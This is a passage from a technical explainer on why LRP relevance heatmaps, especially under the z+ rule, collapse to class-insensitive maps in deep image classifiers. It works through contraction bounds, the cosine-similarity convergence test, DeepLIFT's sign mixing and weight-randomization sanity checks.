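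Class information survives if a network keeps such specialized paths. For example, a network might have one set of neurons for animals and another for vehicles, with no positive connections between them below the output. The columns for the two sets would be orthogonal at every layer, so walks starting from "cat" and "truck" would never meet. The z+ rule would then give different heatmaps for these two classes, though "cat" and "dog" might still look the same.

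A small example shows how quickly the difference can disappear. Suppose that every layer has two neurons and the same transition matrix,

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first neuron sends 70% of its relevance to the first input, and the second neuron sends 40% to the same input. The columns $(0.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$ overlap by $0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7$, so the coefficient is $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$. The starting signals are $(1, 0)$ for one class and $(0, 1)$ for the other.

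| Layers passed | Relevance from (1, 0) | Relevance from (0, 1) | L1 difference | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.838 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.18 | 0.984 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.054 | 0.999 |

Each layer multiplies the difference between the two vectors by 0.3. Both approach $(4/7, 3/7)$, or about $(0.571, 0.429)$, which the matrix leaves unchanged. After three layers, a viewer could hardly see which class the pass started from.

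In a real network the matrix changes from layer to layer, so there is no such fixed vector. The two relevance vectors still approach each other, but both keep changing as they move down the network. Similarly, *Contractive inhomogeneous products of non-negative matrices* (Hajnal, 1979) shows that the products approach a sequence of rank-1 matrices, not necessarily a single one.

### How much the bound proves

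The bound depends heavily on the size of the coefficients. If each of 16 layers had a coefficient of 0.3, the remaining L1 difference would be at most 0.000000009 out of a possible 2. With 0.9 the limit would be 0.37, and with 0.98 it would be 1.45, which would allow very different heatmaps. So the bound alone can't establish that a given network is class-insensitive. That requires computing the coefficients or measuring the collapse directly.

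Computing the coefficients would probably give a pessimistic estimate of how much differences shrink, because each coefficient depends on the two neurons of a layer that overlap least. The full factor applies only when the whole difference sits on that pair. In a wide network, the difference is spread over thousands of neurons in a layer, some with a surplus and some with a deficit, and these largely cancel when the layer below adds them up. This can't happen in the example, because there are only two neurons and the difference always sits on both. A wide dense layer is therefore likely to shrink a typical difference much more than its coefficient guarantees.

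The bound can also fail in the other direction, because one pair of neurons that share no positive input is enough to give a layer a coefficient of exactly 1. The bound then gives no guarantee for that layer, even if all the other pairs overlap almost completely. *Consensus over Random Graph Processes* (2011) notes that, under suitable conditions, a product of several matrices can be scrambling even when the conditions don't require any single matrix to be. The remedy is to treat several layers as one block and compute the coefficient of their product, which is essential for convolutions.

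### Convolutions collapse more slowly

A convolutional layer applies each of its small filters at every position of the image. Each neuron has a position and a channel, which is the set of neurons that share its filter. Neurons at distant positions have no inputs in common, so their columns are orthogonal and the layer's coefficient is 1.

The extreme case is the 1x1 convolution, in which each neuron takes input from a single position, so relevance moves between channels but never to another position. Sixt and colleagues conclude that the collapse then happens separately at each position. After many such layers, every position has its own fixed pattern across channels, and the chosen class determines only the position's total relevance. For an image containing both animals, a heatmap could still show more relevance on the zebra for "zebra" and more on the elephant for "elephant", but it couldn't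 show that the network used different details of the same patch for the two classes.

Convolutions with larger filters also exchange relevance between neighboring positions, but slowly. Consider a strip of seven positions with one channel, where each neuron spreads its relevance evenly over its own position and the adjacent ones. The two end neurons share no inputs after one or two layers. After three, each has sent $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac13 = \tfrac1{18}$ of its relevance to the middle position. The three layers together therefore have a coefficient of $\tfrac{17}{18}$, or about 0.94, compared with 0.027 for three layers of the two-neuron example.

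A remark in *Dobrushin's ergodicity coefficient for Markov operators on cones* (2013) states the general principle for such blocks. If some node is connected to all the others in the product of several successive matrices, and its entries there are at least $\alpha$, the coefficient of the whole block is at most $1 - \alpha$. The 1979 paper on inhomogeneous products gives a related result for speed. It uses the projective distance, which *Diffusion of Context and Credit Information in Markovian Models* also uses to study how Markov chains lose information about their starting state. One way to write it is

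$$d(v, w) = \max_i \ln \frac{v_i}{w_i} \;-\; \min_i \ln \frac{v_i}{w_i}.$$

This distance ignores overall scale, so it is zero for two heatmaps that differ only in brightness. If all products of some fixed number of matrices from the set have only positive entries, the distance falls at least exponentially. In the strip, that number is six, because relevance needs six layers to cross from one end to the other. The distance can therefore also fall exponentially in a stack of convolutions, but by a constant factor per block of several layers.

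How many layers this takes depends on the size of the feature map, the grid of positions in a layer. The last convolutional stage of ResNet-50 has only 7 by 7 positions, as in the strip, and Sixt and colleagues report that a few overlapping 3x3 convolutions still produce considerable collapse across the whole map. Near the pixels, a map can have more than 200 positions per side. Neurons in opposite corners would need over 100 layers of 3x3 convolutions to share an input, so distant positions mix little there. Pooling with non-overlapping windows doesn't mix them either, because two pooling neurons never share an input, so the L1 difference passes through unchanged.

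Convolutions mix distant positions slowly, so rank collapse does not easily explain why VGG-16 gives heatmaps that agree even on where the relevance is. One possible explanation is that the backward pass begins with three dense layers, which connect all positions, so most of the difference between the classes is gone before the pass reaches the convolutions. But Gu and colleagues also got nearly identical maps for eight neurons in the first dense layer, from which the pass goes through only one dense layer.

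The size of that one layer may explain this. It reads 512 channels at each of 7 by 7 positions, so the relevance that a neuron gives to a position is the sum of 512 terms, each an activation times a positive weight (or zero). The activations are the same for every neuron, and the weights partly average out over so many terms. Different neurons would therefore give each position roughly the same total, which depends mostly on how active the position is. Neurons still differ in how they distribute relevance across channels, but the convolutions can remove that difference locally. This argument assumes that a neuron's positive weights aren't concentrated on certain positions, which nobody seems to have tested directly.

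### Simulated chains

Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices to find out how fast the columns align. They used the layer sizes of VGG-16 and started from the output, as the backward pass does. They treated each filter as 1x1, so a layer with 3x3 filters between 256 and 128 channels became a 256 by 128 matrix. After each multiplication, they recorded the median cosine similarity between the columns.

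The comparison covered several kinds of matrices. Some had entries drawn from a normal distribution, with both positive and negative values. Others were made non-negative, either by taking absolute values or by setting the negative entries to zero, which leaves about half of the entries at zero. The comparison also included chains with a ReLU after each multiplication, including one with the trained weights of VGG-16.

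In both the positive and the non-negative chains, the cosine similarity between columns converged exponentially to 1. Setting half of the entries to zero slowed convergence only slightly. After seven multiplications, the columns pointed in the same direction to within machine precision.

This is faster than the worst-case bound suggests, as one would expect if differences cancel in wide layers. The result also fills a gap in the proof, which doesn't guarantee an exponential rate. Sixt and colleagues note that $s_n$ grows by a factor at each step, but these factors have to shrink toward 1 because $s_n$ can't exceed 1.

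The simulation is weaker evidence about complete heatmaps. It treats the filters as 1x1, which leaves out positions, so it tests only how fast the pattern across channels collapses at a single place, and convolutions collapse that pattern well. It also uses random entries, whereas a real z+ matrix contains the activations of a particular image, most of which may be zero. When few neurons are active, the columns share fewer inputs and could overlap less. Trained networks are a better test. Sixt and colleagues sent random relevance vectors through the real backward pass of trained networks and found that the z+ rule was among the methods that converged fastest.

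### The earlier explanation: ReLU masks and pooling switches

Before Sixt and colleagues published their theorem, Gu and colleagues had attributed the insensitivity to ReLU masks, which record the neurons active in the forward pass, and pooling switches, which record the input each max-pooling unit selects. LRP sends relevance only to those neurons and inputs, which depend on the image but not on the class. Gu and colleagues conclude that the same neurons receive relevance whichever class the user picks. The values may differ slightly, but the pattern at the pixels is the same.

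They had first considered whether the class insensitivity came from the error in deep Taylor decomposition, which approximates each neuron with the first-order terms of a Taylor series. They proved that including all the higher-order terms leads to the same rules. They also criticized the theory's assumption that a neuron's relevance equals its activation, which they argue holds only in the last layer.

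The mask explanation is partly right, because the transition matrices are the same for every class. If they differed between classes, the columns could change with the starting signal, and no theorem about a fixed product would apply.

The masks determine which neurons receive relevance, but not how much they receive. The vectors $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$ are non-zero in the same places, yet as heatmaps they would highlight different pixels. Gu and colleagues observe that the values differ only slightly, which the averaging explains and the masks do not.

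The plain gradient allows a direct comparison. Sixt and colleagues write the gradient of the logit for class $k$ as

$$\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial x} = W_1^{\top} M_1 \, W_2^{\top} M_2 \cdots W_n^{\top} e_k ,$$

where $W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$, and $M_l$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each silent one. These are the same ReLU masks, and max-pooling uses the same switches. If the masks fixed the picture, the gradient would also be the same for every class. Its matrices contain negative entries, however, so the cone argument doesn't apply, and Sixt and colleagues found that the gradient doesn't converge to a single direction.

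Gu and colleagues included the gradient among the class-insensitive methods and thought their explanation covered it. Noise may account for part of the disagreement, since two gradient maps, like two z-rule maps, can look alike even when their values differ substantially.

The two explanations also predict different results at the intermediate layers. If the masks were responsible, the maps for two classes should agree about equally well at every layer, since each layer has its own mask. Under rank collapse, the maps should differ most near the output and become more alike with each layer toward the input. The random vectors that Sixt and colleagues sent through trained networks became more alike layer by layer, as rank collapse predicts.

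## Negative relevance and the rules that do not collapse

Sixt and colleagues turned the experiment with random relevance vectors into a general test for rank collapse, which they call cosine similarity convergence (CSC). They ran it on most of the modified backward rules in use in 2020, and only the z-rule and DeepLIFT did not collapse. Both can turn negative relevance back into positive relevance during the backward pass. The alpha-beta rule can also do this when $\beta$ is above 0, but it still collapses at its usual setting, so negative relevance alone isn't enough to prevent collapse.

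### Testing a rule with random vectors

The test begins with an ordinary forward pass, which fixes the transition matrices for one image. The tester picks a layer $k$, replaces the relevance there with a random vector $v_1$, whose entries come from a standard normal distribution, and runs the backward pass from that layer as usual. A second pass starts at the same layer from another random vector $v_2$. At every layer below, the tester compares the two relevance vectors $a$ and $b$ by their cosine similarity:

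$$s_{\cos}(a, b) = \frac{a^{\top} b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

If the product of the matrices between layer $k$ and some lower layer has rank 1, both passes produce multiples of the same vector, so their cosine is 1, or −1 if the multiples have opposite signs. The sign change only swaps red and blue in the heatmap. If the product has a higher rank, two random vectors almost never end up on the same line. A plot of the cosine against the layers therefore shows where the vectors align.

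A cosine of 0.99 means that the two vectors are about 8 degrees apart, and if both have length 1, their difference still has length 0.14. A cosine of 1 − 0.000001 means that they are less than a tenth of a degree apart.

Sixt and colleagues considered a more direct measure, the ratio of the product's largest singular value to its second largest. A rank-1 matrix has only one nonzero singular value, so the ratio grows without limit as the product approaches rank 1. They rejected this measure because the product is too large and its singular values take too much computation. VGG-16 has 150,528 input values and 1,000 classes, so the full product has about 150 million entries. Computing it takes one backward pass per class, while one CSC comparison takes two passes.

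A random vector mixes all the classes but, on average, does not hide the differences between them. Column $k$ of the product is a shared pattern plus a deviation specific to class $k$. Multiplying by a random vector scales the shared pattern by the sum of the vector's entries and adds up the deviations with random signs. For $m$ classes, both terms grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{m}$, so the deviations keep their size relative to the shared pattern. But Sixt and colleagues report the median cosine, so a few classes whose heatmaps differ much more than the rest would go unnoticed.

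In convolutional layers, each cosine compares the channels at one position of the feature map. The score therefore shows whether the pattern across channels has collapsed, but not whether the amount of relevance at each position still differs between classes. To conclude that the whole heatmap is class-insensitive, we also need the random-logit test, which compares complete maps.

### Results for each rule

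Sixt and colleagues used three trained networks. The smallest had four convolutional and two dense layers and classified CIFAR-10 images. The others were VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which has residual connections, batch normalization and a single dense layer. For each network, they took 200 validation images and drew five random vectors per image, which gave 1,000 paths through the network.

| Rule | Result of the CSC test |
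|---|---|
| z-rule | No convergence |
| DeepLIFT | No convergence |
| z+ rule (alpha1-beta0) | Among the fastest to converge; median above 1 − 0.000001 even on the six-layer network |
| Alpha2-beta1 | Converged to at least 0.99 |
| Alpha5-beta4 | Converged considerably on ResNet-50, less strongly on VGG-16 |
| PatternNet | Among the fastest to converge |
| PatternAttribution | Converged more slowly, but still exponentially |
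| DeepLIFT without mixing of signs | Among the fastest; numerical errors on ResNet-50 |

According to their results section, every method except the z-rule and DeepLIFT reached a cosine of at least 0.99. But they write in their introduction that the alpha-beta rule also doesn't converge when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are large enough. The two statements are consistent only if alpha5-beta4 is a borderline case, as the weaker convergence on VGG-16 suggests.

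The collapse under the z+ rule does not require a very deep network. In the six-layer network, the rule brought random vectors within a tenth of a degree of each other. That network had only 10 classes and used images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the result doesn't show how a six-layer network for larger images would behave.

The cosine jumps at the pixels for all rules. Sixt and colleagues attribute this to the small number of color channels, which gives each vector only three entries.

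### What negative entries change

A network with two neurons per layer is enough to show why signs matter. If the columns of the transition matrix sum to 1, it has the form

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} p & q \\ 1-p & 1-q \end{pmatrix}.$$

Two relevance vectors with the same sum differ by a vector of the form $(d, -d)$, and

$$Z \begin{pmatrix} d \\ -d \end{pmatrix} = (p - q) \begin{pmatrix} d \\ -d \end{pmatrix}.$$

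Each layer multiplies the difference between two classes by $p - q$, the gap between the entries in the first row. If all entries are non-negative, $p$ and $q$ lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 in size and the difference can't grow. With negative entries the gap can be any size. Take $p = 1.5$ and $q = -0.5$, so that the columns are $(1.5, -0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 1.5)$:

| Layers passed | Relevance from (1, 0) | Relevance from (0, 1) | L1 difference | Sum of each vector |
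|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | (1.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 1.5) | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | (2.5, −1.5) | (−1.5, 2.5) | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | (4.5, −3.5) | (−3.5, 4.5) | 16 | 1 |

The difference doubles at every layer, and each neuron ends up as evidence for one class and against the other, which is sensible in this case. The matrix is an ordinary alpha-beta matrix with $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, in a network where every neuron has one exciting and one inhibiting input.

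However, signed matrices don't guarantee that a rule keeps all classes distinct. After many layers, both vectors in the table are close to multiples of $(1, -1)$, and a third starting signal such as $(0.9, 0.1)$ would be too. The matrix stretches that direction more than any other, so repeated multiplication again approaches a rank-1 matrix, though with a different pattern from the one non-negative matrices produce. With two neurons, vectors of equal sum can differ only along $(1, -1)$, but a layer with hundreds of neurons has hundreds of such directions. Many classes can stay distinct if the layers stretch many of these directions by similar amounts.

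### The alpha-beta rule with β above 0

With $\beta > 0$, the transition matrix of the alpha-beta rule, $\alpha Z^+ - \beta Z^-$, has negative entries, so the theorem about non-negative matrices no longer applies. Sixt and colleagues found that the usual setting, alpha2-beta1, still collapses.

The contraction coefficient $\delta$ explains how this can happen. If every neuron has inputs of both signs, the columns of $Z^+$ and of $Z^-$ each sum to 1. Both matrices therefore shrink the difference $d$ between two relevance vectors of equal sum, and

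$$\lVert (\alpha Z^+ - \beta Z^-)\, d \rVert_1 \le \left( \alpha\, \delta(Z^+) + \beta\, \delta(Z^-) \right) \lVert d \rVert_1 .$$

If both coefficients are 0.3, the factor for alpha2-beta1 is 0.9, so the difference between the classes still shrinks at every layer. The total relevance stays the same, so the relevance itself can't vanish along with the difference. For alpha5-beta4 the factor is 2.7, and the bound no longer guarantees that the difference shrinks. The bound ensures collapse when both coefficients stay below $1/(\alpha+\beta)$ by some margin. This threshold is one third for alpha2-beta1 and one ninth for alpha5-beta4.

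These are worst-case limits, and a wide layer usually shrinks differences faster. A rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose $m$ neurons pass relevance to $m$ equally active inputs, and the weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero. The entries of each column sum to 1, so they average $1/m$. Around this average they scatter with variance $K/m^2$, where

$$K = \pi(\alpha^2 + \beta^2) - 1 .$$

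The average is the same in every column, so it produces a pattern that all classes share. Differences between the classes must come from the scatter. One backward step multiplies the length of the class-specific part, relative to the shared part, by about $\sqrt{K/m}$ when $K$ is smaller than $m$. If $K$ is larger, the scatter amplifies both parts together, and the relative difference between the classes stops shrinking.

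| Rule | K | Factor per layer, 512 neurons | 128 neurons | 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha1-beta0 | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Alpha2-beta1 | 14.7 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Alpha5-beta4 | 127.8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By this estimate, alpha2-beta1 loses about five sixths of the class difference in each 512-neuron layer. It collapses more slowly than the z+ rule, but four or five such layers still remove nearly all of the difference. Alpha5-beta4 keeps half of the difference in a wide layer and all of it in a narrow one.

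This agrees with the results of Sixt and colleagues, who repeated their simulation of VGG-16-sized chains with the positive entries weighted by $\alpha$ and the negative entries by $\beta$. The chains still converged when $\beta$ was below 4, which is why the team included alpha5-beta4 in their tests on trained networks. At $\beta = 4$, $K$ is about 128, and the convolutional layers of VGG-16 have between 64 and 512 channels. ResNet-50 has layers with up to 2,048 channels, which may be why alpha5-beta4 collapsed more there. The calculation explains the trend but can't predict the cosine for a given network, because trained weights aren't random and neurons with zero activation take no part in the backward pass, which makes the effective width of a layer smaller than its number of channels.

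### Relevance as a difference between two kinds of path

*Playing the Network Backward* gives an exact account of what the alpha-beta rule computes when $\beta > 0$. Zhang and colleagues had already described the z+ rule exactly as a random walk, but their account treats relevance as a probability, which can't be negative, so it doesn't extend to $\beta > 0$. Montavon and colleagues had left the general case as an open problem.

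The alpha-beta rule can be described by a random walk that carries a sign and a weight. The walk starts at the output neuron with a positive sign. At each neuron it chooses the positive or the negative contributions with probability one half each, then moves to an input with probability equal to that input's share of the chosen contributions. It multiplies its weight by $2\alpha$ after a positive choice and by $2\beta$ after a negative one, and a negative choice also flips its sign.

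Let $\Gamma_{p,+}$ be the expected weight of the walks that reach pixel $p$ when it is the positive player's turn, and $\Gamma_{p,-}$ the expected weight of those that reach it on the opponent's turn. The theorem is that

$$R_p = f_k(x) \left( \Gamma_{p,+} - \Gamma_{p,-} \right).$$

Each pixel's relevance is the difference between two non-negative quantities. A path that passes through an even number of negative weights counts for the class, and one that passes through an odd number counts against it. Inhibiting an inhibitory neuron therefore counts as positive evidence. With $\beta = 0$, paths through negative weights contribute nothing, and the formula reduces to the z+ rule.

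The formula also shows how much the rule relies on cancellation. At every neuron, the expected weight of the walk grows by a factor of $\tfrac12 \cdot 2\alpha + \tfrac12 \cdot 2\beta = \alpha + \beta$. Over the 16 layers of VGG-16, the alpha2-beta1 rule gives paths a total weight of $3^{16}$, or about 43 million, yet the positive and negative totals differ by exactly 1. Paths that pass only through positive weights have a total weight of $2^{16} = 65{,}536$.

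If positive and negative paths bring nearly equal amounts of relevance to the same pixels, most of it cancels and the heatmap is smooth. Otherwise, the relevance left at each pixel is a small difference between large numbers, and neighboring pixels can easily have opposite signs.

### The price of a large β

The same growth occurs in the transition matrices. The absolute values in each column of $\alpha Z^+ - \beta Z^-$ sum to $\alpha + \beta$, so the total absolute relevance can grow by that factor at each layer while the signed sum stays equal to the logit. The factor is 1 for the z+ rule, 3 for alpha2-beta1 and 9 for alpha5-beta4. In the two-neuron example the factor was 2, and the vector $(4.5, -3.5)$ after three layers has an absolute sum of 8 and a signed sum of 1.

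Sixt and colleagues observed this effect on VGG-16, where the alpha5-beta4 maps collapsed less but were also noisier. In the calculation for wide layers, the scatter of the entries both keeps the classes apart and makes the map rough. Raising $\beta$ to make the map more class-sensitive therefore also adds noise.

In 2025, Binder and colleagues put limits on the growth. They write the rule with $\alpha = 1 + \beta$ and scale the starting signal so that it sums to 1. After $t$ layers, the positive relevance sums to at most

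$$2^{t-1}(1+\beta)^t ,$$

and the negative relevance to no less than $-2^{t-1}\beta(1+\beta)^{t-1}$. For $\beta = 0$ there is no negative relevance, and the total stays at 1 at any depth.

The proof goes layer by layer. Let $P$ be the total positive relevance in a layer and $N$ the size of the total negative relevance. Positive relevance in the next layer down can come from positive relevance that passes through positive contributions, or from negative relevance that passes through negative ones. The same reasoning applies to negative relevance, so

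$$P' \le (1+\beta)P + \beta N, \qquad N' \le \beta P + (1+\beta) N .$$

Binder and colleagues round one term up at each step to get a simple formula. Adding the two inequalities without rounding gives $P' + N' \le (1+2\beta)(P+N)$, where the factor is again $\alpha + \beta$. The rounding greatly loosens the bound in a deep network. For $\beta = 1$ and 16 layers, their formula limits the positive relevance to 2.1 billion times the starting total, while the sum of the two inequalities limits it to 21.5 million times that total.

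Neither limit depends on the size of the network's weights. The corresponding bound for the gradient contains the norm of every layer's weight matrix, so it can become very large when the weights are large. But the limits don't measure class sensitivity. The limit for the z+ rule restricts only the amount of relevance, not where it goes, so it would be the same even if the rule's heatmaps differed completely between classes.

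Binder and colleagues wanted the bounds in order to calculate how many heatmaps to average. Users in medical imaging often run a network on many altered copies of an image, for example with different colors, and average the resulting heatmaps. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of copies they need from the range of values that a heatmap can take. With a range of 1, as for the z+ rule, about 184 copies are enough to bring a pixel's average within 0.1 of its long-run value with 95% probability.

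This guarantee is too weak to be useful for a single pixel. A 224 by 224 image has about 50,000 pixels, so the average pixel receives about 0.00002 of the total relevance, and an error of 0.1 would be 5,000 times as large. For $\beta = 1$, the range in the formula is in the billions and the guarantee is even weaker. The practical evidence comes from their measurements.

They computed heatmaps for the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images on ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2-S and Swin-V2-Tiny, a transformer. For each image they averaged the maps of 25, 50 or 100 altered copies, repeated this with a separate set of copies, and measured the distance between the two averages. Because the methods produce values on very different scales, they also rescaled each average to length 1. The table shows how many times larger the median distance was for the squared gradient than for the alpha-beta rule, using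 100 copies with random noise and rescaled averages:

| Network | Gradient compared with β = 0 | Gradient compared with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | 5.0 | 2.1 |

Averages settled much faster with $\beta = 0$ than with $\beta = 1$, for which the distance was about two and a half times as large on each network. The distance is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, so alpha2-beta1 would need about six times as many copies for an equally stable average. On ResNet-50, the advantage of $\beta = 1$ over the gradient disappeared with only 25 copies.

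The stability of the z+ rule is an advantage only if the map is also informative. Part of that stability probably comes from the collapse, since a map that is unaffected by changes in the upper layers' relevance will vary less from copy to copy. Nobody seems to have separated this effect from the benefit of avoiding cancellation.

Raising $\beta$ can delay the collapse, but too high a $\beta$ also makes the heatmaps less faithful, meaning that covering the pixels they rank highest lowers the network's output less. Binder and colleagues found this in a comparison over 1,000 ImageNet test images on the same three networks.

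Users can also admit negative relevance more gradually, with a rule called LRP-gamma. It adds a bonus to the positive contributions before it computes the shares:

$$v_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} \left( z_{i'j} + \gamma z_{i'j}^+ \right)} .$$

With $\gamma = 0$, the $\gamma$-rule is the z-rule, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the z+ rule. For a neuron with relevance 3 and contributions of 3, 1 and −1, $\gamma = 1$ gives shares of 2.57, 0.86 and −0.43. The rule should collapse faster as $\gamma$ increases, but Sixt and colleagues didn't test it.

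### The z-rule is the gradient times the input

The z-rule also has signed transition matrices whose columns sum to 1 (without biases), but it doesn't collapse. Sixt and colleagues explain this with the known result that, in a network with only linear layers, ReLU and max-pooling, the z-rule assigns to each pixel its value times the gradient of the logit with respect to that pixel.

The proof takes a few lines. Write the relevance of each neuron as its activation times some factor, $R_j = a_j g_j$. The z-rule then gives

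$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, a_j g_j = a_i \sum_{j \text{ active}} w_{ij}\, g_j ,$$

because $a_j / z_j$ is 1 for an active neuron, and an inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on. The factor of neuron $i$ is therefore $g_i = \sum_{j \text{ active}} w_{ij} g_j$, which is the chain rule for the gradient. At the output, the relevance of the chosen neuron is its logit, so the factor there is 1, just as in an ordinary backward pass. At the pixels, this leaves

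$$R_p = x_p \, \frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial x_p} .$$

The denominator $z_j$ must include the bias, as it does in Bach and colleagues' version. LRP-epsilon changes the denominator slightly, so the equality is only approximate for that rule.

This also means that the noise in z-rule maps comes from the gradient itself, not from small denominators, as is commonly thought. In the earlier example with contributions of 3, 1 and −3.9, the shares were huge because the denominator was only 0.1. But a ReLU neuron with those contributions has an activation of 0.1, so its relevance is $0.1g_j$. The 0.1 cancels, and the neuron passes on $3g_j$, $g_j$ and $-3.9g_j$. Binder and colleagues note that other researchers have found that gradient noise increases with depth.

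The equivalence also explains why the class information survives. The gradient is a product of weight matrices and ReLU masks. The weights have both signs and typically average about zero, so the columns share almost no pattern to which the relevance vectors for different classes could converge. The estimate for wide layers leads to the same conclusion. Signed contributions largely cancel, so a typical neuron's total is only about $\sqrt{m}$ times the size of one contribution. Its shares are therefore about $1/\sqrt{m}$ in size, far larger than their average of $1/m$, and $K$ is about as large as $m$. At that value the class difference no longer shrinks relative to the shared part.

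The z-rule and the alpha-beta rule sum over the same paths but weight them differently. *Playing the Network Backward* proves that, ignoring biases, a neuron's value before ReLU is a sum over all paths from the pixels to that neuron through active neurons, where each path contributes the pixel value times the weights along it. The z-rule gives each pixel the sum of the contributions from paths that start there, at their actual sizes. The alpha-beta rule rescales the positive and negative contributions separately at every neuron so that their totals always have the ratio $\alpha$ to $\beta$, even at a neuron that received strong excitation and almost no inhibition.

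That rescaling may be why alpha-beta maps with a moderate $\beta$ look cleaner than z-rule maps. But it discards information about how strongly each neuron was inhibited, which the z-rule retains.

### DeepLIFT and the effect of mixing signs

DeepLIFT is the only rule in the study that avoids collapse without reducing to a gradient. It explains the difference between the logits of the image and a reference input, such as an image of zeros or a blurred copy. It passes finite differences backward instead of the gradient, which measures the effect of infinitely small changes. It also keeps positive and negative relevance in two separate vectors, $r^+$ and $r^-$.

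Sixt and colleagues attribute its behavior to the way it handles linear layers. For positive relevance, the rule is

$$r^{+}_{l-1} = M_{>0} \odot \left( (W_l^{+})^{\top} r^{+}_{l} + (W_l^{-})^{\top} r^{-}_{l} \right),$$

where $W_l^+$ and $W_l^-$ hold the positive and negative weights, $M_{>0}$ selects the neurons whose activation is higher for the image than for the reference, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The rule for $r^-$ has the same form. The second term in the bracket lets negative relevance from the layer above become positive relevance when it passes through a negative weight.

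In a network with a trunk neuron and a stripe neuron, the trunk neuron counts against the class "zebra", so it might have a relevance of −0.5 when the user asks about that class. If the stripe neuron inhibits the trunk neuron with a weight of −2, the stripe neuron receives a relevance of $(-2) \cdot (-0.5) = 1$. Stripes count for "zebra" because they suppress evidence for something else. If the user asks about "elephant", the trunk neuron has positive relevance, and the same weight makes the stripes count against the class. The z+ rule ignores the negative weight in both cases.

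Sixt and colleagues tested whether this mixing prevents the collapse by passing positive relevance only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative weights. The two vectors then propagate independently, each through its own chain of matrices. The positive chain consists of non-negative matrices, so it should collapse. The negative chain consists of non-positive matrices, but multiplying them in pairs gives non-negative matrices, so this chain should collapse too.

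The altered DeepLIFT collapsed, and was among the fastest methods to do so. On ResNet-50 the cosine fell to 0 in the layers nearest the pixels, which Sixt and colleagues attribute to numerical instability. The collapse is the best evidence that signs are responsible, because everything else about the method stayed the same. Comparing the z+ rule with the z-rule is less conclusive, because those rules also differ in how they normalize the shares.

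The experiment does not show how much mixing is necessary. The alpha-beta rule also mixes signs, since its matrix turns negative relevance into positive relevance wherever a contribution is negative, yet alpha2-beta1 collapses. The normalization is probably an important difference. DeepLIFT's linear rule uses the weights without normalizing them, so a neuron with strong inhibition passes on a lot of relevance of the opposite sign. Alpha2-beta1 always passes on twice as much through positive contributions as through negative ones, and within each sign the shares of many inputs average out to much the same pattern.

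Sixt and colleagues suggest that new rules could pass back negative relevance the way DeepLIFT does. That would fix the collapse, but the user would still have to choose a reference, and a heatmap computed relative to a black image can differ from one computed relative to a blurred image. The CSC test can't determine which of the two is right.

### Related failures with other causes

PatternAttribution shows that a rule with negative entries can collapse because of the data. It comes from the same work as PatternNet, which replaces each neuron's weight vector $w$ in the backward pass with a pattern that estimates the signal in the neuron's input $h$:

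$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[h]\, w}{w^{\top} \mathrm{cov}[h]\, w} .$$

Multiplying by the covariance matrix $\mathrm{cov}[h]$ turns every weight vector toward the direction in which the inputs vary most, so the patterns of different neurons resemble each other. Sixt and colleagues found that for almost all VGG-16 layers, the pattern matrix's largest singular value was more than six times the second-largest. PatternAttribution multiplies these patterns by the weights, entry by entry. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that this product collapses. They observed a collapse and signs that successive layers tend to stretch the same direction, but they had only one set of patterns to examine. Guided Backprop fails for another reason. The negative values it discards on the way back depend on the starting signal, so the backward pass isn't a fixed matrix product and the theorem about non-negative matrices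 doesn't cover it. Sixt and colleagues' results agree with an earlier theoretical analysis, which concluded that Guided Backprop tends to reconstruct the input image instead of explaining the decision.

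## What randomizing the weights shows, and the dispute over it

A heatmap that doesn't depend on the class probably doesn't depend much on the weights of the upper layers either. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a direct check, the weight-randomization test, which compares a trained network's heatmaps before and after replacing some of its weights with random numbers. Whatever the network learned is in its weights, so a heatmap that stays the same can't explain what it learned. The z+ rule fails this test, but several of LRP's developers have disputed how much such a failure proves.

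### The original test

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of trained networks in two ways. In the cascading variant, they gave the output layer new random weights, then the layer below it, and so on down to the first layer. In the single-layer variant, they randomized one layer and left the others as trained. After each step, they computed a new heatmap for the same image and compared it with the original.

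They used four similarity scores: SSIM, the correlation between the two maps' histograms of gradients (HOG), and two Spearman rank correlations, one on the signed relevances and one on their absolute values. HOG records the direction of the edges in each patch, and the Spearman correlations compare how the maps order the pixels.

For example, the gradient of the linear model $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the explanation. A method whose explanation doesn't change is invariant to the weights. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a user can reject a method if its invariance conflicts with the task. Debugging is one such task, because a model's errors are in its weights.

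"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" did not test LRP. Its largest experiment progressively randomized the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 blocks. The gradient map changed, but Guided Backprop's map did not, however much of the network was random. The map from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop's map by Grad-CAM's, didn't change either.

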